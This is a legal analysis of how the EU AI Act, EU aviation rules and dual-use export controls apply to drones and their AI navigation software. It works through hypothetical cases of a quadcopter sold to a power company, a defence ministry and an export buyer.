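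The line between national security and public security is difficult to apply to a product. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in very similar terms, and that terrorism and cyberattacks can belong to both. The remaining difference is that a threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou observes that when a provider markets a system, nobody can determine at what point one kind of threat turns into the other. A drone that patrols a substation to guard against copper thieves serves public security at most, but the same drone on the same route might serve national security a month later, after intelligence that a foreign state plans sabotage.

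The table applies these distinctions to some typical drone tasks in the EU.

| Task | Within the exclusion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor scouts a river crossing for an army exercise | Yes | The purpose is military, and the contractor's private status is irrelevant |
| An army maps a forest fire for the fire service | No | The purpose is civilian protection |
| Frontex watches a sea border | No | The activities of EU security agencies are within the Act |
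| A security firm patrols a football stadium | No | The purpose is public security at most |
| An intelligence service watches a railway that it expects a foreign state to attack | Probably | The threat is serious and specific, and it concerns the state |

A government cannot make the exclusion apply just by invoking national security. The Commission cites the Court's ruling that member states define their own essential security interests, but that taking a measure to protect national security does not by itself exempt them from EU law.

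A future judgment could also narrow the exclusion for private companies. Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity", but Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Because this argument concerns national security, the risk is probably smaller for a firm that supplies an army than for one that does surveillance for an intelligence service. A provider that sells to police forces, border guards or infrastructure owners should assume that the Act applies unless it can identify a specific national security task and the system has no other purpose.

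### What counts as evidence of purpose

Article 2(3) refers to "purposes" rather than the Act's defined term, "intended purpose". The provider's intended purpose is still the natural measure for a sale, because the buyer's later plans may be unknown. Whether a use is excluded depends on what the user does with the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the instructions, sales material and technical documents named in the definition of intended purpose. The draft deals with whether a system's purpose makes it high-risk, so it applies to the military exclusion only by analogy, but in both cases a provider may describe its product in a way that keeps it out of a stricter category. Under the draft, merely stating that certain uses are excluded is not enough if the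 provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the material. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission treats the feasible and reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

By the same reasoning, a line in the terms of service that says "for military use only", a military product name or green paint would not help a company whose website shows its tracker following cyclists. Richard Ryan, the drone law barrister, writes in sUAS News that companies sell the same radio detection and optical tracking equipment to protect airbases and, "with a different sticker", stadiums, prisons and private estates. Ryan thinks clients who work on counter-drone systems rely on the exclusion too early because they regard detecting hostile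 drones as inherently a security function.

A customer list is useful mainly for disproving a claim that a system's purposes are exclusively military. If a power company bought the system from the provider for inspection, the claim is false. But a list that contains only defence ministries does not prove the claim, since a ministry can buy a drone for disaster relief and the provider may be advertising to civilian buyers without having found one yet.

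Technical evidence can support the documents. A detector's list of object categories may help show a military purpose, but visual navigation software is weak evidence for or against one.

Plans for a later civilian product do not give a current product a civilian purpose. The Fourth Law, for example, sees uses for its autonomy software in logistics and agriculture, but its current guidance module would gain a civilian purpose if a sales brochure offered that module to farmers.

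The provider makes this assessment itself, and in the draft guidelines the Commission leaves checking it to national market surveillance authorities. A provider that relies on the exclusion should therefore write down its reasons at the time of sale and keep the contract, manual and marketing material that support them.

### What "exclusively" requires

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act only when their purposes are "exclusively" military, defence or national security. Recital 24 begins "If, and insofar as" and omits "exclusively". The difference could determine whether a single civilian purpose brings a system within the Act for every use, or only for the civilian part of its life. Under the first reading, an army that bought a commercial drone would have to follow civilian AI rules in combat. Under the second, a provider could sell one program to a military customer and a civilian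 customer and owe duties only for the civilian sale. The article's own wording supports both readings, since "where and in so far" comes shortly before "exclusively".

Most of the difficulty disappears if the test applies separately to the marketing, the putting into service and each use. The rest of Recital 24 supports this approach:

- A provider that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must make sure that it complies with the Act.
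- An army can use that same system for military purposes, and this use stays outside the Act.
- An army can also take a system that its provider marketed only for civilian purposes, modify it or leave it as it is, and use it outside the Act.

A recital cannot override an article, but the European Commission adopts the same reading. In its example, a company offers a biometric identification system for several purposes, including law enforcement and national security. The company must comply with the Act, while a security agency that uses the system for national security does not have to.

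The AI Act's articles have no separate provision for dual-use systems, but Recital 24 covers them, and the Commission uses the term "dual use" when it explains the recital. Commentators sometimes overlook this rule. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, as saying that the Act "does not explicitly address" dual-use systems, which is true only of the articles.

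Many companies that build for both markets are likely to face this question. Besliu gives the example of IndraMind, which the Spanish company Indra designed to automate critical defence operations and also intends for civil infrastructure. If Indra markets it in the EU as one AI system for both purposes, the Act covers it. The German company Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, and told Besliu that no customer has deployed the computers or the sensors for civilian purposes. If either product contains an AI system, the lack of civilian use supports excluding it but doesn't settle the question, because marketing the product for civilian purposes would be enough to bring it within the Act.

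The Act regulates AI systems, and two systems can share code. The exclusion for a military drone therefore does not extend to an inspection drone that runs the same tracker, and selling the inspection drone does not automatically bring the military one within the Act. A company that sells a distinct military version, with its own documentation and no civilian buyers, has a good argument that this version is exclusively military. But if the two versions differ only in name, an authority could reasonably treat them as one system with two purposes.

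A company can sell the same system to civilian and military customers, because Recital 24 lets armed forces use a system that complies with the Act. It needs a second version only if the military customer wants something that the civilian rules would prevent or make too expensive. Vogiatzoglou therefore overstates the burden in concluding that suppliers to both markets will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not.

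The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a package of measures to speed up rearmament, points out that member states can set up regulatory sandboxes for high-risk AI systems relevant to defence. In these sandboxes, companies develop and test AI under official supervision. They are most useful to companies whose systems also have a civilian purpose, because companies have no duties under the AI Act to prepare for when a system is exclusively military.

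### Cases A and B: the power company and the defence ministry

In Case A, the manufacturer supplies its quadcopter to a European power company for inspecting transmission towers. The supply takes place in the Union and the purpose is civilian. Photographing insulators for maintenance does not counter a serious threat to the state, even though a working electricity grid matters to national security. The military exclusion therefore does not apply, and the Act covers the tracker in the vision module. The flight controller's fixed logic is outside the Act regardless of the exclusion, because it is not an AI system.

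In Case B, the manufacturer sells the same drone to a European defence ministry, and the exclusion applies differently to the two parties. If the ministry uses the drone for reconnaissance, its use is outside the Act, even though the brochure mentions only inspection. Inspecting power lines on the ministry's own bases is harder to classify, because powering a base arguably serves defence but the task is the same as the power company's. According to Vogiatzoglou, the Court has long interpreted security exceptions to EU law strictly, so the ministry would be safer treating such inspections as within the Act.

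The manufacturer remains within the Act in Case B because it already markets the system for a civilian purpose, and the ministry's order does not remove that purpose. It could argue that the ministry's units are a separate supply for exclusively military purposes, and the words "in so far" give that argument some support. But it would gain little by winning, because the software it supplies to the power company has to meet the Act's rules anyway.

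The argument would be stronger if the ministry ordered a different product, such as one with a tracker retrained on armoured vehicles. The manufacturer should give that version its own name, version number and manual, use the contract to limit it to military tasks, and keep it out of the civilian catalogue. That version would then probably qualify for the exclusion, while the inspection drone would remain subject to the Act.

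## Finding which civilian duties apply to a drone within scope

The tracker in Case A is an AI system under the AI Act, but that alone places few duties on its manufacturer. For AI systems in general, the Act bans certain practices, calls on providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, and requires openness about some uses. Ryan's article in sUAS News gives an example that surprises drone operators, who must inform people in a crowd if the drone's software sorts them by biometric traits, however high the drone flies. Inspecting power lines does not trigger this duty.

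The Act's demanding requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, apply only to high-risk AI systems. They cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to (Article 6(1) and Annex I) or because of its use (Article 6(2) and Annex III). A drone's AI system that is high-risk on the first ground is regulated through aviation law, while one that is high-risk because of its use must meet the Act's full requirements.

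### High-risk because of the product

Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by a law in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before sale.

A part is a safety component if it has a safety purpose or if its failure would create danger. The provider decides whether a part has a safety purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems note that the provider has much less control over whether failure would be dangerous, because that depends on the system's architecture and behaviour. An obstacle-avoidance network is still a safety component if a fault can steer the drone into a bystander, even if the manufacturer calls it a convenience feature. The danger has to be real in the context of the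 product, not just theoretically possible. In the Commission's examples, drone software that forecasts crop yields is not a safety component, but software that decides where to spray chemicals may be one, because it could overlook people nearby.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added much of this to the Act. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception does not mention property, although the definition of a safety component does. A manufacturer whose drone could damage a pylon but is unlikely to hurt anyone would be safer counting the property risk when deciding whether a system is a safety component.

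### High-risk because of the use

William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has its own list of uses, so selling to a police force does not by itself make a system high-risk. The law enforcement entries concern tasks such as judging how reliable evidence is or how likely a person is to offend, and none of them covers a tracker that follows a suspect's car.

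The border control entries in Annex III include AI that detects, recognises or identifies people. A detector that border guards use to find people crossing a frontier is therefore high-risk, even if it has the same architecture as an insulator detector. Annex III also lists remote biometric identification, under biometrics.

Annex III's critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in the management and operation of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Ryan warns that a counter-drone system that automatically classifies an intruder near an airport is "not obviously outside the high-risk net". But the entry does not list airports, so a system that protects a power station is a clearer candidate for high-risk classification.

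Article 6(3) exempts some systems that match an entry but pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning. Without the exemption, the provider must meet the Act's full requirements, whether or not the software runs on an aircraft.

### Why the product route leads to aviation law

Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and radio equipment, and a high-risk AI system in one of these products has to meet the Act's own requirements. Aviation is in Section B. Point 20, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 as far as it concerns the design, production and placing on the market of unmanned aircraft, their parts and the equipment to control them remotely.

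Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act apply to a system that is high-risk because of a Section B product. Article 6(1) classifies the system. Article 60a, new in 2026, lets member states permit real-world tests under a plan agreed with the authorities. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 covers reviews of the Act. None of these provisions sets requirements for how a drone manufacturer designs or documents its AI.

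Oddly, the wording of Article 2(2) exempts a high-risk navigation network from even the Act's light general duties, such as supporting staff knowledge of AI, while a harmless photo-sorting program on the same drone remains subject to them.

Article 108 links the AI Act to aviation law by adding a clause, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, to several articles of the aviation regulation. Under the clause, when the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 "shall be taken into account". This binds the Commission, so a manufacturer gets a duty only when the Commission adopts such a rule.

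Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, added the same clause to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53), which cover fields such as crew training, air operations and aerodromes. The legislators called this a technical correction. Little changed for drones, because Article 108 had already amended Articles 57 and 58, which give the Commission its powers over unmanned aircraft.

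The legislators treated machinery more strictly than aviation. They moved machinery law from Section A to Section B but ordered the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into it through rules that apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation clause has no deadline, and its phrase "taken into account" is less strict than the machinery provision, under which the new rules must ensure that the requirements "are reflected". *Why are product conformity regimes relevant to high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, predicts that many AI systems in aerospace will be high-risk. That is probably right, but for now the classification brings few concrete duties.

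### When the requirements start to apply

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III)
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product (Annex I)
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market when the rules began to apply

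Other high-risk systems already on the market stay exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the legislators, the date the first unit of a type and model went on the market applies to all later units, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged model after the deadline. Retraining a detector might count as a significant change, since new weights can alter what the system does.

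The classification of a drone's navigation software takes effect on 2 August 2028, but the date the requirements start to apply depends on when the aviation rules are ready.

### How far EASA has got

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares those rules for the Commission. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has four parts: a general framework, guidance on complying with it, changes to the rules for the fields in Article 108, and changes to the rules for other fields. EASA intends to amend the regulations on drone products, drone operations and drone airworthiness.

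On 10 November 2025, EASA published the general framework for comment as a draft rule, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and incorporate the framework into the rules for each field. EASA's list of its main AI publications, in a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference (EASA, 2026), did not include the second proposal. Drone manufacturers therefore had a general draft to work from but no draft rules for drones.

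The framework depends partly on how much the system does without a person. EASA distinguishes four levels, and the table adds a possible example of each from power-line inspection.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to decisions | Software that files flight footage |
| 1 | Assists a person | A detector that marks insulators on the pilot's screen |
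| 2 | Acts or decides under human oversight | A drone that steers itself around a tower while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A drone that inspects a line without a pilot watching |

NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised machine learning. It would cover a navigation network trained on labelled images, but not an avoidance policy trained by reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) addresses reinforcement learning and Level 3, in which the human user may be in another place or not present, in a draft of its third AI concept paper. The draft was released in June 2026 and is open for comments until 12 August. The concept paper is guidance, so manufacturers of the most autonomous drones are furthest from having settled rules.

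### What a learned navigation function would have to prove

EASA expects more evidence as the risk rises and as people or the aircraft rely more on the AI. A neural network that only cross-checks a satellite position should therefore need less evidence than one that steers a drone on its own beside a live power line. The list below applies the questions in EASA's conference paper to a network that estimates a drone's position from camera images.

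- **Operating limits.** The manufacturer states the heights, speeds, terrain, light and weather in which the network should work, and the uses it rules out.
- **Training data.** It shows how it chose, labelled and protected the images, and that they represent those conditions. Images of summer fields say little about snow.
- **Performance.** It tests the network on images it has not seen before, including abnormal and rare situations such as glare or still water.
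- **Robustness.** It shows that small disturbances, such as a dirty lens or vibration, don't cause large errors.
- **Safety assessment.** It works out how a wrong position could cause a collision, and what prevents this.
- **Human role.** It shows that the pilot gets a warning in time and can take over. EASA considers it insufficient merely to put a person "in the loop".
- **Monitoring.** After delivery, it watches for declining performance, cyber threats and incidents, and controls any change to the network.

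A safety assessment has to show how often the error exceeds the distance to the nearest wire, not just the average error.

Conventional visual navigation that falls outside the definition of an AI system needs none of this AI-specific evidence, but it must still meet the ordinary aviation rules. For a path planner that counts as AI but involves no training, the data requirements in Article 10 of the Act cover only the data used to test it.

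### Small drones that need no certificate

EU drone law sorts flights by risk into the open, specific and certified categories. Most small drones fly in the first two and never receive an aviation certificate. Many instead carry a class label from C0 to C6 under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which sets product rules for drones. Whether their AI can be high-risk depends partly on who checks the design.

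| Drone | Who assesses the design | Third-party condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Classes C1, C2 and C3 | An independent body | Yes |
| Classes C0, C4, C5 and C6 | The manufacturer, if it applies the available harmonised standards; otherwise an independent body | Probably, on the Commission's draft reading |
| Unlabelled drone for medium-risk flights (SAIL III) | The designer, by declaration | Probably not |
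| Certified drone | EASA | Yes |

SAIL is a scale for the risk of a planned flight. Under EASA's *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III*, the designer declares that the drone meets the safety objectives. Such a declaration is hard to describe as third-party assessment.

The second row is less certain. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats self-assessment as equivalent to third-party assessment if the law allows self-assessment only when the manufacturer applies official standards that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements. The drone rules require the manufacturer to apply such standards only where they exist. If the standards have gaps, the manufacturer can argue that the two kinds of assessment are not equivalent.

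Even for a C2 drone, which clearly meets the third-party condition, it is unclear which section of Annex I applies. One reading is that Section A applies, which would bring in the Act's full requirements. According to a recital published on EUR-Lex, drones for certain low-risk flights should not go through standard aeronautical compliance procedures. The product rules for these drones resemble those for Section A goods, with a CE mark and independent testing bodies. Almost every small drone also has a radio link, which makes it radio equipment under the Radio Equipment Directive, listed in Section A. The directive exempts only certified drones that operate solely on protected aeronautical frequencies.

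On the other reading, small drones belong in Section B with the rest of aviation. The Commission adopted the drone product rules under the aviation regulation, and point 20 covers placing unmanned aircraft on the market without limiting this to certified ones. This reading is stronger, and the 2026 amendments strengthened it. Under the new Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment required solely for risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts toward high-risk classification. The Radio Equipment Directive allows manufacturers to assess the safety of their own products, as the Commission confirms in its draft, so the directive does not normally make a drone's AI high-risk.

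Machinery law doesn't change this result. It applies to drones only for risks unrelated to flight, such as a folding arm that traps a finger, and it is now in Section B too. Toy drones are an exception, because toy safety law remains in Section A.

The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026 before the amendments, do not settle the question for drones. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Until the Commission settles the question, a manufacturer that relies on Section B should record why.

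### Drones on military or police duty

The aviation regulation has its own exclusion, in Article 2(3)(a), for aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police, search and rescue, firefighting, border control, coastguard or similar work. The work must be in the public interest, under a member state's control and responsibility, and carried out by or on behalf of a body with public authority. A private contractor's drone can therefore be excluded while it searches for a missing person on behalf of the police.

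Unlike the AI Act's exclusion, this one covers police and rescue work. It also applies flight by flight and does not require the aircraft's purposes to be exclusively military. A fire service's drone can be outside EU aviation law during a fire and within it the next day, when the service rents it out to film a concert.

Member states must ensure that these flights are conducted with due regard for the regulation's safety objectives, and they can apply parts of the regulation to them. Otherwise, national law governs the flights. On a border guard's drone, the detector that looks for people has to meet the AI Act's full requirements, because border control is in Annex III. But the navigation network that keeps the drone from crashing may face no EU requirements for AI, at least if the manufacturer built the drone only for state duties. If the manufacturer also sells the drone to civilian buyers,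 the ordinary product rules apply to those sales.

### Case A, function by function

The power company in Case A is not doing a public authority's work when it inspects its transmission towers, so EU aviation law applies to its flights. The table assumes that the quadcopter has a C2 or C3 label and that an independent body has therefore assessed it. The last two rows cover functions that the manufacturer might add later.

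| Function | AI system? | Safety component? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller with fixed logic | No | Not relevant | Aviation rules only |
| Visual navigation by conventional geometry | Probably not | Not relevant | Aviation rules only |
| Tracker that only turns the camera | Yes | No | Light general duties under the AI Act |
| Tracker that steers the drone | Yes | Probably | High-risk from August 2028, with requirements through aviation rules |
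| Learned obstacle avoidance | Yes | Yes | As for the tracker that steers |
| Software that judges insulator damage | Yes | Possibly, for the electricity supply | Possibly high-risk under Annex III, with full requirements from December 2027 |

The tracker's status depends on what it controls. If it only turns the camera, losing track of the insulator results in a bad photograph. If it also steers the drone, the same mistake could cause a collision with a live conductor or a worker on the tower. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having the flight controller keep a minimum distance regardless of the tracker's output. The manufacturer could then argue that a tracker failure endangers nobody, but it would need a failure analysis to support this.

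The drone product rules make a similar distinction by defining a payload as equipment not used in operating or controlling the aircraft in flight. A camera that only photographs insulators is payload, but the camera in Case A's vision module is not, because the drone also uses it to navigate.

Damage assessment could bring the heaviest duties, even though the software may run on an office computer after the flight. The Commission's draft counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the maintenance could cause physical harm, and a cracked insulator can bring down a live line. The provider would have a good case for the Article 6(3) exemption if the software only sorted photographs for an engineer who examined all of them, but a much weaker case if the power company repaired only the insulators the software flagged.

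## Classifying aircraft and navigation parts under export control lists

The vision module in Case C leaves the Union, so the AI Act barely applies to it, but export control does. The EU requires a licence to export anything on its dual-use list, whoever the buyer is. Sales within the EU, like those in Cases A and B, usually need no licence, because most listed items can move freely between member states. The manufacturer should still classify its products before it takes an order from outside the EU. Norway and Great Britain count as outside the EU for this purpose.

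### How to read a control list

The EU's control list is Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. In November 2025, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole annex with a new text of about 250 pages. The list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. Drones are in Category 9 (aerospace and propulsion), and most navigation equipment is in Category 7 (navigation and avionics).

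In an entry number such as 9A012, the 9 is the category and the letter gives the type of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning technical know-how. The last three digits show where the entry comes from. Entries numbered below 100 mostly come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, and those numbered from 100 to 199 come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR).

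Besides technical thresholds, entries often depend on how closely a part is tied to a listed product. "Usable in" is the broadest wording, since it covers a part that could work in a missile even if nobody made it for one. "Designed or modified for" is narrower, and "specially designed for" is usually the narrowest.

The EU list has no general definition of "specially designed". The MTCR annex has a strict one, under which a part is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The definition in American export rules is longer. It first covers any part or software made for use with a listed product, then excludes it if, for example, it does the same job as one already in production for unlisted products. A program that runs unchanged on listed and unlisted drones has a good chance of falling outside either definition, but a version rewritten for the listed drone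 has a much weaker case.

Software and technology have their own entries, which usually refer to the equipment entries. Entry 9D004, for instance, includes software specially designed or modified to operate a drone listed in 9A012. Technology is listed only if it is "required" for a listed product, meaning it is peculiarly responsible for reaching the listed performance. An entry about endurance can therefore cover know-how about efficient motors but not know-how about recognising insulators. Technology that meets this test stays listed even if the recipient wants it for an unlisted product.

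Under the annex's general notes, a listed component makes the whole product listed only if it is the principal element of the product and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. To decide whether a component is the principal element, the exporter has to weigh its quantity, its value and the technological know-how involved. An expensive listed thermal camera on a cheap quadcopter could meet this test.

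### Where the entries come from

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has 35 members and deals with rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Neither is a treaty, and the members of each agree on control lists by consensus and then write them into their own law.

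Russia belongs to both groups. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it has blocked many new controls in Wassenaar, but the group has continued some of its work. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites a Wassenaar list from December 2024 as one source of the 2025 changes.

The EU got around the vetoes using its existing law. The Commission can update the annex to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted, even if not every Wassenaar member agrees. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all committed to control additional items. According to the University of Liège (2025), EU governments endorsed these controls to address risks on which the international groups could not reach unanimity. The EU gives the additions numbers in the 500s, such as 3A501 for certain electronic components. Russia can therefore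 no longer keep an item off the EU list, but the EU's own governments still have to agree.

The Commission used the same method in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combines decisions from Wassenaar and two other groups with further commitments by the member states. The resulting list, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, has applied since 20 November 2026.

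The 2026 update does not seem to have changed the drone entries. *Check your material master*, a summary by the export control software company AEB, mentions additions for semiconductor equipment, electronic components, special materials, information security and gas turbine technology, but no change to a drone or navigation entry. The EU was also not implementing decisions by the MTCR, the source of the long-range drone entries. The 2025 wording used below should therefore still be current. But the update adjusted some parameters and definitions, so an exporter should compare the final classification with the new text.

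### What the drone entry measures

Entry 9A012.a covers drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural sight, if they also meet one of two conditions:

- The maximum endurance is at least 30 minutes but less than 1 hour, and the drone is designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.
- The maximum endurance is 1 hour or more.

With T for the maximum endurance in minutes and G for the gust speed in km/h, a drone that can fly out of sight is listed if

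T ≥ 60, or 30 ≤ T < 60 and G ≥ 46.3.

The exporter calculates endurance for a standard atmosphere at sea level without wind. "Natural sight" means unaided vision, apart from glasses or contact lenses, so a drone flown by its own video feed is beyond natural sight once it is too far away for the pilot to see directly. The operator is whoever "initiates or commands" the flight, so a drone that flies its whole mission alone still has an operator and is not exempt from the entry for lacking a pilot.

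The second part of the entry, 9A012.b, covers only equipment specially designed to convert a crewed aircraft into a listed drone, and certain combustion engines for flying above 15,240 metres. An autonomy stack sold as a kit for turning a light aeroplane into a drone could therefore be listed, but this part does not cover the same stack sold for a small quadcopter.

A separate entry, 9A112, covers drones that can fly 300 km. It also covers drones that have, or are designed to carry, a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, if they have "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" or a person can fly them out of direct sight. This is the only mention of autonomy in the two drone entries. It sets no threshold for how well the drone must fly itself, and remote piloting out of direct sight is enough to meet the condition without autonomy.

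Autonomy used to matter more under 9A012. Until the mid-2010s, the entry covered drones with autonomous flight control and navigation regardless of their endurance, as well as guidance and control systems specially designed for them. By then, hobby drones had these functions too, and the Wassenaar states replaced the autonomy test with one based on endurance and the ability to fly in gusts. The paragraphs that once listed the control systems are now marked "Not used".

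The change made the entry easier to apply, because a laboratory can measure endurance more easily than autonomy. But the entry leaves out many of the drones used in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian units use DJI's Mavic camera drones for reconnaissance. DJI advertises the Mavic 3 with a flight time of 46 minutes and a wind resistance of 12 metres per second, and on those figures it falls just short of the EU entry. Most small FPV drones fly for less than 30 minutes, so 9A012 does not cover them, however accurately their software steers. Armed forces use both types in enormous numbers. Military lists may still cover a drone built or modified for attack.

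### The quadcopter's calculation

The quadcopter in Cases A and B flies for 42 minutes, which puts it in the range where gusts matter. Its brochure gives a gust limit of 12 metres per second:

12 m/s × 3.6 = 43.2 km/h

This is 3.1 km/h below the threshold, so on its published figures the drone is not listed in 9A012. The threshold is about 12.9 metres per second, so a rating of 13 would bring the drone into the entry.

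Because the margin is so small, the manufacturer should not rely on the brochure alone. The entry is based on what the drone is designed to withstand, and a marketing department may publish a more cautious figure. If the engineers designed and tested the aircraft for gusts of 15 metres per second, a brochure figure of 12 does not keep it off the list. The manufacturer also needs to check whether its figure refers to gusts or steady wind, because a drone rated for a steady wind of 12 metres per second may stay stable in stronger gusts.

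A higher-capacity battery can bring the drone into the entry even if its wind resistance doesn't change. To fly for 60 minutes instead of 42 at the same power, the drone needs 60 ÷ 42 = 1.43 times as much energy, so a battery that stores 43% more energy at the same weight would be enough. A heavier battery would have to store more than that, because the motors would also have to lift the extra weight. Since the test is maximum endurance, a manufacturer that sells an optional long-life battery for the drone should include it in the calculation.

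Most software improvements do not change the classification. The manufacturer could add obstacle avoidance, a tracker that never loses an insulator and navigation without satellites, and the aircraft would remain outside 9A012. Flight-control software is the exception because it can keep the same airframe stable in stronger winds. An update designed to handle gusts of 13 metres per second would bring a drone with a 42-minute flight time under 9A012. The manufacturer should therefore check the classification when it releases new flight-control software, as well as when it changes the hardware.

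The quadcopter falls far short of the 300 km threshold in 9A112. At 15 metres per second for its full 42 minutes, it would cover 37.8 km. To reach 300 km in that time, it would have to average about 429 km/h.

If a larger battery caused the drone to become listed, navigation software specially designed for it could become listed too. If the same software still runs on the 42-minute model, the manufacturer can argue that it is not specially designed for the listed one.

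Exporters of listed items do not always need an individual licence. The EU's general authorisation EU001 covers exports of most listed items to nine destinations, including Norway, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ukraine is not among them, so exporting a listed drone there would require another authorisation, usually an individual or global licence from the national authority.

### Navigation parts and the vision module

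In Case C, the manufacturer sells only the vision module, so the module has to be classified as a separate product. The aircraft's endurance does not affect the hardware's classification. The table lists the entries most relevant to navigation.

| Entry | Item | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 7A001 and 7A002 | Accelerometers and gyroscopes | Stability and noise of the sensor |
| 7A003 | Inertial equipment that computes position or heading | Accuracy, including how fast the position error grows |
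| 7A005 | Satellite navigation receivers | Government decryption, or an adaptive antenna that suppresses jamming |
| 7A103 | Other navigation equipment, including autopilots and integrated navigation systems | Mostly listed sensors, or design for missile-range systems |
| 7D002 | Source code for inertial navigation equipment | No performance threshold |
| 7D003 | Software that improves navigation | Whether it reduces errors to the levels in entries such as 7A003 |

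Entry 7A003 comes closest to measuring how well an autonomy stack works. It covers inertial equipment for aircraft, land vehicles or vessels that keeps its position error to 0.5% of the distance travelled or less without satellites or another position source. It also covers equipment with a built-in source, such as a satellite receiver, if the position stays accurate to better than 10 metres for up to four minutes after that source is lost. Both accuracy limits use circular error probable, the radius of a circle that contains half the measurements.

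Good visual navigation can reach these figures. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 2.4 km in four minutes, so an error of 10 metres is about 0.42% of the distance. A module that stays this accurate under jamming would meet the accuracy figure, provided it counts as inertial equipment.

It is unclear whether entry 7A003 covers the module in Case C. The entry describes equipment that uses accelerometers or gyroscopes to find position or heading without needing an external reference once aligned. The module has motion sensors, but it also uses pictures of the ground, which seem to be an external reference. This suggests that 7A003 does not cover it. If the module's drift is well above 0.5%, the manufacturer does not need to settle the question. If the drift is close to that figure, the manufacturer should ask the national licensing authority before shipping it.

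Entry 7D002 covers source code for operating or maintaining any inertial navigation equipment, including equipment too inaccurate for 7A003. It also covers source code for attitude and heading systems, which measure an aircraft's tilt and the direction it faces. A program that combines camera images with motion sensor data may fall within this wording. The manufacturer could then ship the module with compiled software without a licence but need one to send the buyer the source code. Ukrainian drone makers often adapt modules to their own aircraft, so a buyer could well ask for the source code. Separate rules exempt published code, such as PX4's.

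Protection against jamming can affect how a satellite receiver is classified. An ordinary receiver in the quadcopter is unlisted. If the manufacturer adds an antenna array that detects a jammer and automatically stops receiving signals from its direction, 7A005 may apply. Visual navigation also works despite satellite jamming, but no entry in Category 7 lists it for that reason.

The manufacturer must also check the module's companion computer against Category 4, its encryption against Category 5 and its camera against Category 6. An ordinary daylight camera and a small commercial computer are unlikely to be listed. The module in Case C is probably outside the navigation entries when the manufacturer ships it with compiled software. Its tracker raises separate questions under the military lists.

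### China controls more of the autonomy stack

China's new rules regulate parts and know-how that the EU's drone entry leaves out. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) announced them with the customs administration and a department of the Central Military Commission on 19 October 2026, in *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号*. They took effect on 18 November.

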